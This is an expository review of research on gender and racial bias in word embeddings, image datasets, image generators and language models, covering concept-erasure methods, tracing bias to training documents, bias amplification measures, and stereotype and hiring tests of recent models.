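*LEACE* (2023) shows that linear classifiers can't use gender if and only if the average vector is the same for men and women. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so when the average vectors match, the average scores do too. The usual loss functions are convex, so variation around an average can't lower the expected loss. The classifier therefore can't do better than one that ignores the vector and always gives the same answer. If the average vectors differ, some linear classifier can exploit the difference.

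With two groups, removing a single direction is enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that projecting out the difference between the two groups' average embeddings once hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and changed other words' neighbours less. The longer procedure gave better WEAT scores.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the averages while changing the vectors as little as possible:

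r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average of all vectors. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the component along the difference between the two groups' averages, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from x. It uses only averages and covariances, so it takes one calculation instead of dozens of training rounds.

Even for linear classifiers, LEACE's guarantee applies only to the population as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this from hiding gender within each group that a task separates, such as nurses. Suppose a feature equals 1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with equally many people of each kind. Its average is 0 for both women and men, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but among nurses it reveals each person's gender.

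*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes that a linear score can still be useful for ranking one group above the other when their averages are equal. If four men each score 1 and four women score 0, 0, 0 and 4, both groups average 1, but the man scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible man-woman pairs.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

Researchers usually test these methods on a dataset built to resemble part of online recruiting. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 short English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. A classifier predicts each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which names the job. For each occupation, they compared the shares of women and men whom the classifier identified correctly.

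Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons. A classifier based on which words occur in a biography correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. If a recruiter contacted those people, the imbalance would grow. Across occupations, the gap between the rates at which women and men were correctly identified closely followed women's share of the occupation.

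Deleting first names and words like "she" and "Mr" narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. But a classifier could still tell women's biographies from men's 65.5% to 68.2% of the time in a sample balanced by gender and occupation. It relied partly on remaining words such as "husband" and "women". For classifiers built on averaged word embeddings, the correlation between the gap and women's share of the occupation fell only from 0.86 to 0.71.

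Ravfogel and colleagues left the names and pronouns in the biographies and tried to remove gender from the vectors instead. Both they and *LEACE* report results for BERT, a language model that computes a vector for a whole passage. The gap in this table is the root mean square across occupations, so 0.184 corresponds to a typical difference of about 18 percentage points:

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
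|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection, word embeddings | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| Nullspace projection, BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE, BERT | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, BERT, occupation classifier refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

The last row, which matters most in practice, shows that most of the gap came back when the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the vectors that LEACE had changed. No linear classifier could predict gender across all the biographies, as LEACE guarantees, but the gap compares women and men within an occupation, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem and trained each of their gender classifiers on a single, randomly chosen occupation. This probably explains why their gap stayed small after they retrained the last step of their system, although accuracy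 fell by five or six points.

### Protection against nonlinear classifiers

Most modern systems are nonlinear, so they may still recover gender from embeddings that are guaranteed to hide it only from linear classifiers. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Gender could in principle be as hard to detect in the embeddings as the contents of an encrypted message.

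Recent methods have made gender harder to recover from word embeddings but have not fully prevented it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) shows that classifiers can still partly recover gender after earlier methods are applied, including some designed to stop nonlinear classifiers. The paper's method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to transform the vectors. Each network lowers a statistic that measures both linear and nonlinear dependence on gender, while preserving information about the original vectors and, where labels exist, the occupation.

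*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a better trade-off between removing gender and predicting occupation on the same biographies. With vectors from a DeepSeek model, its method kept 76% accuracy on occupations when a classifier could predict gender about 57% of the time, compared with roughly 50% to 70% for Obliviator. With LLaMA, it kept about 81% when gender accuracy was about 63%. These figures depend on the classifiers trained after the erasure, and a different classifier might recover more gender information, as the small neural network did after nullspace projection.

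### Erasing associations or acting fairly

All these methods assume that a representation without gender is better. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reject this aim because they think, as Narayanan also wrote in his blog post, that no algorithm can tell prejudices from innocuous associations. Erasing gender would also remove facts from a system, such as which jobs men and women do. The researchers would keep the associations and compensate for prejudice using knowledge of the society in which the system operates. For instance, a hiring program could keep what it has learned about language while its owners check whom it recommends and correct the result.

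Bolukbasi and colleagues grant that gender associations can be useful statistics in some applications, but recommend erring on the side of neutrality. In their example, someone searches for a doctoral student in computer science at a particular university. Two web pages are identical except that one student is called John and the other Mary, and a search engine that uses the embedding ranks John's higher. Even if most computer scientists are men, that fact doesn't help the searcher, because both pages already give the student's field.

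Some people object that we should change society instead of its word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues reply that software should at least not amplify the bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues' work supports this concern by showing that a system that acts on an existing gender imbalance in an occupation can make it worse. They simulated a series of selections in which the people one classifier recognised became the candidates for the next, and the smaller gender's share shrank each time.

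Removing gender from an embedding also protects people when developers download it without knowing about its stereotypes, whereas correcting a system's decisions requires every developer to know about the problem and measure it.

Erasing gender sometimes removes little useful information. Deleting names and pronouns from the biographies reduced accuracy by almost nothing, and nullspace projection raised it from 78.2% to 80.1% for the classifier based on which words occur. In medicine the loss could be serious, since a patient's sex can affect the diagnosis.

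The evidence favours the view of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues that fairness should be judged in the finished system, because no erasure method makes it safe to skip testing there. Ravfogel and colleagues themselves leave that testing to the user. Developers can still use erasure where tests show that it helps. In coreference, it halved the gap with almost no downside.

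## How much of a model's bias its training data explains

A word embedding gets its stereotypes from its training text. To find out how strong those stereotypes will be and which parts of the text are responsible, researchers can remove documents, train the embedding again and measure what changed. Researchers studying large image models have mostly compared the finished model with its training data instead, and these comparisons are easy to misread.

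### Tracing a WEAT score to single documents

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, defined a document's contribution to bias as an embedding's WEAT score minus the score it would have had without that document. Measuring this directly would mean training a new embedding for every document, and one of their collections had 1.4 million, so they developed a way to estimate it for embeddings trained with GloVe.

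Each document adds its own counts to the table that GloVe fits, so leaving a document out means subtracting them. For each word in the WEAT lists that the document contains, the new vector is approximately

w̃ ≈ w − H⁻¹[∇L(X̃) − ∇L(X)].

Here L is the word's part of GloVe's loss, ∇L is its slope, X and X̃ are the word's counts with and without the document, and H is how fast the slope changes as the vector moves. Statisticians call this kind of estimate an influence function. Normally H covers all of a model's parameters at once, which would make it far too large to use. Brunet and colleagues held the context vectors fixed so they could solve for each word separately. They then put the new vectors into the WEAT formula.

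They applied the method to 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and 1,412,846 articles that the *New York Times* published between 1987 and 2007. The association of men with science and women with the arts had an effect size of 0.96 in the Wikipedia articles and 1.14 in the *Times* articles. To check the estimates, they removed whole sets of documents and retrained the embeddings from several random starting points. The estimated and actual scores agreed closely (r² of at least 0.985), although the method underestimated the change when the association reversed.

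| Collection | Documents removed | Share of collection | Change in WEAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Wikipedia | 10 | 0.03% | −40% |
| Simple Wikipedia | 30 | 0.10% | −57% |
| Simple Wikipedia | 100 | 0.34% | −147% |
| Simple Wikipedia | 300 | 1.02% | −187% |
| *New York Times* | 1,000 | 0.07% | Association reversed |

When Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 *Times* articles that contributed most to the GloVe score, the effect size in word2vec also fell, from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant loss of accuracy on analogies. Removing articles at random rarely made a significant difference.

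The score is the net effect of articles that strengthen the association and articles that weaken it. The most influential article changed the score by only about half a percent, but removing a thousand that all shift it in the same direction lets the opposing articles outweigh the rest. Because these effects partly cancel out, they aren't shares of a total. This is how 300 Wikipedia articles could account for 187% of a score, and why it would be wrong to conclude that 0.07% of the articles caused the association.

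Most of the influential articles made sense. For example, an obituary of the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand strengthened the association, and an article headlined "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones, which fits the earlier account of second-order similarity.

But many of the articles were influential because they contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. A single article can supply a noticeable part of the evidence about a rare word, and WEAT gives that word as much weight as a common one. Changing the text changed the score, so the experiment shows that the text determines the score. It also shows that a WEAT score can depend on so little text that deleting a few articles about astronomers could improve it.

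### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Retraining a large image model thousands of times is too expensive. Until recently, researchers also could not properly compare such models with their training data, because the people in the pictures had not been labelled. Many of these models were trained on LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million web pictures with their captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in nearly all of it, using about 376 million pairs they had retrieved in 2022, before more of the links stopped working.

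An object detector first drew 277 million boxes around people. Girrbach and colleagues discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, since gender was hard to judge in them, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. They then had three vision-language models label a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. From the boxes on which the models agreed, they chose 100,000 to train a classifier, and this classifier labelled the rest. (For "mixed", they accepted some boxes on which only two models agreed.)

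They trained a second classifier for race and ethnicity in a similar way. To find enough examples of each group, they searched the captions for words related to particular countries, then kept the boxes where all three models' labels matched the search. All these labels record how software classified a person's appearance, which may differ from how that person identifies.

Of the people, 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women, with the rest mixed or unclear. About 28% were labelled White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half had no clear race label.

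Girrbach and colleagues next searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "suspect". They compared each group's share of the matching pictures with its share of the whole dataset:

| Group | Change in share among crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
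| East Asian | −22% |
| White | −22% |

These changes are relative. An increase of 206% means that the Middle Eastern share roughly tripled, for example from 2% to 6%, so White people may still outnumber Middle Eastern people in these pictures. The search also matched any caption containing a listed word, such as "battery", "hacker" or "prosecution", even if the picture showed no criminal. A model trained on these pairs is still trained on the word and the face together.

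Negative language in general followed a similar pattern. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% were negative for pictures of men, 21% for pictures of women and 40% for pictures of Middle Eastern people.

### From captions to models

Girrbach and colleagues then used the labels to test how well the pictures' gender balance predicts a model's associations. They took 2,261 categories of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", from an earlier study of Google Images. For each category, they collected the pictures whose captions contained the word, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the percentage that showed women.

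They compared these percentages with the behaviour of two kinds of model. CLIP gives captions and pictures vectors that can be compared by cosine similarity. Its bias for a category c was

d(c) = (mean of cos(x, c) over pictures of women − mean of cos(y, c) over pictures of men) / (standard deviation over all the pictures).

This is similar to WEAT but uses pictures in place of attribute words. The other model, Stable Diffusion, generates pictures from a written description, or prompt. Girrbach and colleagues used prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", aimed for 100 clear pictures per category, each showing one person, and counted the women.

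They then fitted a straight line to the 2,261 points. R² is the proportion of the differences between categories, measured as variance, that the line accounts for:

| Model | Test pictures | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CausalFace, a set of faces | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| CLIP | Phase, an annotated image dataset | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| CLIP | LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Its own output | 0.80 | 0.64 |
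| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Its own output | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The CLIP figures in the table are for one model, and 11 others showed similar trends. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of a larger dataset, LAION-5B, which Girrbach and colleagues expected to resemble LAION-400M.

The results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the categories occurred often enough with people who were not White. This is a serious gap, since some of the dataset's most harmful associations concern race. The line also did not fit well for 59 crime words or 42 personality traits. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small number of words. Another likely reason is that nearly all the crime words leaned male in both the captions and the model, so there was little variation for a line to explain.

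### What an R² of 0.64 means

Girrbach and colleagues summarise their result by saying that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. A reader could easily take this to mean that the data cause 60–70% of the bias and the model adds the rest. As with the correlation of 0.90 between word vectors and employment, however, a close fit doesn't rule out exaggeration. The table gives the percentage of women in the pictures that four invented image generators produce:

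| Women in the training pictures | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C | Generator D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 30% | 45% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 55% | 40% |

A straight line fits all four perfectly, so R² is 1 every time. But only A matches its data. B doubles every imbalance, C halves it, and D shows 20 percentage points fewer women than its data in every category. The slope and height of the line distinguish these cases, but R² measures neither. For CLIP, even the slope and height wouldn't show whether the model's bias is larger or smaller than the data's, because the model's is a scaled difference between cosines and the data's is a percentage.

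The unexplained part is equally hard to interpret. A category needed only 100 captions to be included, and a percentage based on so few pictures is imprecise, which lowers R² even if the model copies its data exactly. A model can also learn an association from words that often occur with the category's name, and this influence comes from the data too. Girrbach and colleagues tried more complicated curves, but these raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

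They also suspect that the true relationship for Stable Diffusion is S-shaped, so that moderate imbalances in the data become extreme in the output. Many categories that were mostly female in the captions still produced mostly pictures of men. Generators B and D above each show a simple version of one of these patterns.

A model's output matches its training data more closely in some cases than in others. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate speech into languages where a speaker's words may need a masculine or feminine form. The systems' training data leaned masculine overall, but none of the systems closely matched the data's balance of masculine and feminine forms for individual terms.

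### When a model exaggerates its data

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) made bias amplification a research topic. It studied systems that label a picture's activity or objects and the gender of the person in it. For each activity, the researchers calculated the share of women or men in the training pictures and in the system's labels for new pictures. Amplification is the increase in the majority's share from the first to the second. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the system's labels, an amplification of 0.17.

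The average amplification was 0.050 for activities in the imSitu dataset and 0.036 for objects in the COCO dataset. It was larger where the training data were lopsided, at 0.072 for activities and 0.081 for objects with at least a 70% majority. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, so the average for activities comes from large increases in some of them.

A system can exaggerate an imbalance in its data just by maximizing its accuracy. Suppose it can identify the cook's gender in half the pictures but not in the other half. Its most accurate option is to label every unclear picture "woman", which is right 67% of the time. It then labels 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5% of the cooks as women. The real system's errors may have had other causes, but the example shows that amplification doesn't require any fault in the data beyond the original imbalance.

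After training, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the predicted labels for a whole batch of pictures together, aiming to keep each activity's gender ratio within 5 percentage points of the training ratio. On the test pictures, this lowered average amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 for activities and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Wang and Russakovsky found flaws in this measure in *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021). Men appear in about 71% of COCO's pictures of people but only 56% of those with an oven, so ovens are associated with women. The 2017 measure treats ovens as a male category because men appear in more than half of the oven pictures. When the system exaggerated the association with women by reporting even fewer men with ovens, the measure therefore showed a reduction in bias.

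The measure also mixes two kinds of error. In pictures with keyboards, the men's share rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the system's labels, one of the best-known results of the 2017 paper. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two ways in which this can happen:

- A person's gender affects the object label: P(system reports a keyboard | man) − P(keyboard | man) = 0.0020 − 0.0032 = −0.0012.
- The object affects the gender label: P(system reports a man | keyboard) − P(man | keyboard) = 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08.

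The system reported too few keyboards in pictures of men and too many men in pictures of keyboards, so the fault was in how it labelled gender. Men also made up about the same share of the keyboard pictures as of all the pictures, so the training data hardly linked keyboards with men.

Wang and Russakovsky's measure averages each kind of difference separately over all pairs of groups and objects. It reverses the sign for pairs that occur together less often than chance would predict, so a positive result always means a stronger association. They tested it by masking out the people in the pictures. The old measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which would suggest that hiding people's appearance made the system more biased. The new one showed that gender had less effect on the object labels (from 0.001 to −0.005), while objects had more effect on the gender labels (from 0.027 to 0.049). With the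 people hidden, the system had to predict gender from the surroundings. A developer who doesn't need gender labels can avoid this second kind of error by not predicting gender.

Much of the amplification originally found in COCO came from the system's general tendency to answer "man". It labelled people as men in 75.6% of the pictures, although men were in only 71.2%. The old measure counted 87% of the objects as male, so this tendency registered as amplification for most objects. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the score required for the system to answer "man" so that it gave that answer at the correct overall rate. Average amplification, by the old measure, fell from 0.040 to 0.001, a larger improvement than Zhao and colleagues had achieved with a more complicated correction.

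A model that doesn't amplify bias may still be unfair. Wang and Russakovsky examined predictions by COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will offend again. The software showed almost no amplification, but it wrongly classified people as high risk at very different rates in the two racial groups they compared. Its training labels come from arrest records, which reflect past policing, so predictions that match those labels may still be unjust.

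The result also depends on what one compares the model with. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model, FitBERT, choose pronouns for people in various occupations. Its choices exaggerated gender stereotypes when compared with equal numbers of "he" and "she" (amplification of 0.137) or with Wikipedia, part of its training text (0.037), but softened them when compared with American employment (−0.125).

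### Prompts that differ from captions

Even with the training data as the baseline, one has to decide which part of the data to use. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures for 62 occupations with training pictures whose captions named the same occupations. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

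|G − 50| − |T − 50|.

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those the model generated, so amplification was 15 percentage points. The average amplification over all occupations and four prompts was 12.57 points.

The prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the training captions did. People who write captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics contained a word that revealed gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Women made up only 10% of the engineers whose captions gave no gender, the same percentage that Stable Diffusion produced.

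Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts:

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those with no words that reveal gender | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Those most similar, with no words that reveal gender | 4.35 |
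| All, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the model's amplification because it includes captions that state a gender. The model nearly always drew a woman when a caption said "female mechanic", so those images are little evidence of its assumptions. For captions that gave no gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still far below 12.57 but statistically distinguishable from zero.

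People who use an image generator usually type short prompts, so they get 10% women among engineers whatever the explanation. But the remedy depends on the explanation. If the model has correctly learned what engineers look like in pictures whose captions don't mention gender, raising the percentage of women in the training pictures may achieve little, because the captions for many of the added women would mention their gender. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the captions to resemble the way people write prompts.

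The same mismatch affects the test by Girrbach and colleagues. They counted all captions that contained a category's name, then gave Stable Diffusion short prompts with no mention of gender. This may be one reason categories with mostly female pictures so often produced men. Matching the captions to the prompts might bring the percentages closer together and change R², but only repeating the analysis would show by how much.

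Seshadri and colleagues also point to a source of bias outside the data they examined. Stable Diffusion uses an existing CLIP model to process prompts. Some of what looks like amplification by Stable Diffusion could be inherited from that model's training data, which is not public.

### Different results from the same trained model

The amount of bias can change even when the data and the trained model stay the same. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The user or developer chooses the number of steps and a setting called guidance, which determines how strongly the prompt influences the picture. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) varied these settings without retraining.

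When Stable Diffusion 2.1 was asked for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", men's share of the pictures rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. Picture quality stopped improving well before the men's share stopped rising, which suggests that a developer could use fewer steps and get slightly less biased pictures of equal quality. The gain would be small, since even at the least biased setting only about one in twenty of the lawyers was a woman.

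Roos and colleagues didn't estimate the share of men among lawyers in Stable Diffusion's training data, so these figures don't show which settings amplify bias. They could measure amplification in smaller models, which they had trained on datasets with a known bias. These models' pictures were less biased than the training data when guidance was weak and more biased when it was strong. Strong guidance moves each picture towards what is typical of its category, and in a biased dataset the typical picture matches the stereotype.

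Training data can't explain a difference in bias between two settings of one model. It also makes little sense to divide a model's bias into a part due to data and a part due to everything else, much as one can't say what share of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Researchers can establish how the bias changes when they alter one thing and hold the others fixed.

### Experiments on the training process

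In a 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues argue that AI research should move in this direction. They say most researchers examine finished models and fix the problems they find without learning why the behaviour developed. They name three increasingly difficult goals: predicting a model's properties from its training setup, intervening while training is going wrong, and designing training that reliably produces a chosen result. Developers can already predict a language model's overall loss from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. Biderman and colleagues want similar predictions for bias, and they consider fairness research further behind than several other fields.

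Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession as often as they appear in American employment statistics. Its developers would have to choose the percentage of women in the training pictures. Matching the employment statistics isn't enough, as the work on amplification shows, and no existing training method guarantees the result. They conclude that attempts at fairness "remain guesswork" unless researchers trace causes through every stage of training.

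This overstates the case somewhat. Wang and Russakovsky removed nearly all the measured amplification in COCO by adjusting one threshold, and they could check that it worked without a theory of how the system had learned. Biderman and colleagues accept that developers often need quick repairs. Their argument is stronger for claims about causes. A second training run on changed captions can show what effect the change has, which a correlation across 2,261 categories can't.

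Such runs are affordable with small language models, like those in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). The researchers added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, which enlarged the training text by about 59%. Bias normally grew steadily during training, but the added sentences largely prevented this, and with enough training the models performed almost as well as without them. In a control run, the researchers instead duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences. This hurt performance just as the reversed sentences had at first, but bias fell only slightly, so most of the reduction in bias must have come from balancing the genders. Repeating the gender-balanced training from other random starting points gave similar results.

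*Rewriting History* (2025) proposes a more targeted version of this experiment. It describes how to find training documents that mention particular professions, reverse the gender of the pronouns in them, and measure the effect on coreference. This would directly test whether a language model links nurses with women because "nurse" and "she" occur in the same documents.

A single training run can mislead, though. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares language models trained from different random starting points and on different mixtures of text. Overall bias rose quickly early in training and then levelled off, whatever the starting point, but some types of bias varied a great deal from run to run. Changing the mixture mostly left the overall pattern intact, and its effect on a particular type of bias depended on which body of text the researchers started with. Adding more text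 from one source did not always move the bias steadily in one direction. To measure how a dataset affects a model's bias, researchers therefore need several runs per dataset and a separate result for each type of bias.

The training stages after pretraining can change a language model's bias again. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia (2026) studied OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models, and found that each of these stages made the models more likely to assume that a person with a given occupation was a woman.

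## Gender stereotypes in current language models

Unlike word2vec and GloVe, today's language models compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs. No single vector stands for "nurse", so tests like WEAT are hard to apply. Another difference is that developers train today's models further after pretraining, using judgements of their answers. This training can keep a stereotype out of a model's answers without removing the association behind it. Most studies of current models examine only their answers, which makes it hard to tell how much of any bias came from the training text.

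### Vectors that depend on context

A language model starts, like word2vec, with one fixed vector per word. It then passes the vectors of a whole passage through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other words, usually earlier ones, into each word's vector. Suppose one entry in each vector represents gender, with positive values for female, and "nurse" starts at 0.3. In "his first day as a nurse", a layer might add 70% of the value for "nurse" to 30% of the value for "his", which is −0.8, for a result of −0.03. With "her" at 0.8 instead, the result would be 0.45. Real models do this with thousands of entries over dozens of layers, and they recompute the percentages for every passage.

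WEAT needs one vector per word, but a current language model's vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. A researcher therefore has to choose a sentence, and a different one may give a different score. Owners of commercial models also often keep the vectors secret. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, wanted to compare GPT-4's vectors with its answers but had to use two separate OpenAI embedding models as stand-ins. Scores from those vectors correlated at only 0.36 with scores from GPT-4's answers, although this rose to 0.72 when they averaged the scores across prompts for each stereotype.

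### Training on judgements of answers

A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers. Then people, or another program, compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred ones more likely. Many methods also penalise large departures from the model's earlier behaviour. With such a penalty, ideal training would give each possible answer y to a prompt the probability

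p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where p₀ is the probability before this training, r is a score that reflects the judges' preferences, and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model answers "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether women are bad at managing people. If "no" scores 4 points higher and β is 1, "yes" falls to about 0.8%. Now suppose the model writes "she" in 90% of its stories about nurses. This stereotype is visible only across many stories, but judges compare two at a time and have no reason to object to "she" in either. So r is the same for both pronouns, and the ratio stays at nine to one.

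Real training is more complicated than this formula because all of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, so changing one kind of answer also affects others. Only experiments can show what happens to the gender associations.

### Association tests in prompts

Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test to prompts. Each prompt listed some words and asked the model to write one of two names or group labels after each. For school subjects and gender, the score is

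bias = N(girl, humanities)/N(girl) + N(boy, science)/N(boy) − 1,

where N(girl) is the number of subjects paired with "girl" and N(girl, humanities) is how many of those are humanities. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In one answer, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities and arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

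Researchers ran 33,600 prompts on eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama 2, and found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. All eight models linked science with boys. Yet GPT-4 had done well on tests of explicit bias. It gave the correct answer, that there was not enough information, to 98% of ambiguous questions.

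In a second test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. The bias was weaker when the prompt concerned only one person. For example, GPT-4 mostly answered yes when asked whether a female student should study science.

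Forcing a choice can exaggerate a weak association. If a model is only slightly more likely to pick "Julia" for "wedding", it will pick "Julia" every time when it always gives its most probable answer. The prompts also contain two recognisable groups of words and two names, so a model may sort them by stereotype because that is the most obvious way to complete an odd task. Bai and colleagues varied the wording and the order of the words, so a quirk of one prompt is unlikely to explain the results, but the design of the task still could.

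They also reported that a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. For this analysis, GPT-4 completed both tests in a single prompt. Its word pairs were already in the text when it made the decision, so the correlation may partly reflect consistency with what it had just written.

All eight models had gone through later training, and the main comparison didn't include versions from before that training. The study therefore shows that the models' output was stereotyped, but not where the stereotypes came from. Bai and colleagues offer only hypotheses, including that training on comparisons between answers amplified bias in relative decisions.

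Newer models still show stereotyped associations in some tests. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether seven models paired Dutch street language with names that suggest a migration background. All seven did, but the effect was strongest in Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 and minimal in Qwen3-30B. Because the test concerned ethnicity, it is weak evidence about the size of gender associations in the same models.

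Larger models also had stronger associations in Bai and colleagues' tests. *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of gender stereotypes in 30 languages, found the same pattern across five sizes of Qwen 2.5. But *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) found that smaller models generally relied more on stereotypes when they guessed people's gender from their social circumstances, so the effect of size seems to depend on the task.

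### Younger women in pictures, text and résumés

Age stereotypes can be compared with official statistics. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, however, women looked or were younger than men. For example, female celebrities pictured on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, social categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age (r = 0.87, over 3,495 categories). Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

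The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write résumés for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names, chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. It wrote 20 résumés for each combination of occupation and name, 34,560 in all. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

GPT-4o mini also scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age added 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, a difference of 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored above young men.

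Because the model scored résumés it wrote itself, the gap may reflect differences in their contents as well as a preference about age or gender. Scoring the same résumé under a male and a female name would separate these two effects.

The study gives better evidence than the prompt tests do that models inherit bias from their training data. Guilbeault and colleagues measured the kind of online material that developers use for training, and they found the association in GPT-2, which OpenAI released without training it on judgements of its answers. The census comparison makes it unlikely that the models merely reflect the ages of real workers. Later training is also an unlikely source of this bias, because developers who try to reduce sexism have no obvious reason to make models portray women as younger. But the researchers could not examine GPT-4o mini's training data or compare it with an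 earlier version, and they leave the causes open.

### Models that favour women or show no gap

In hiring tests, recent models more often favour women than men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often thirteen models said yes to male and female candidates in résumé screening. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the oldest, significantly favoured men. Ten models significantly favoured women, and two showed no significant gap:

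| Model | Gap in favour of women (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.11 (not significant) |

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) had five models score pairs of equally qualified candidates in a Japanese setting. Female names raised the scores by 0.16 points on average. The effect was clearest for GPT-4o (0.38 standard deviations of the differences within pairs), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.34) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.31), and it was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B (0.07). Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured women in this test but not in the previous one. The tests differed in country and in how the model had to answer, and a numerical score can reveal a preference too weak to turn a "no" into a "yes".

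*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. One prompt meant to reduce bias made LLaMA 13B up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

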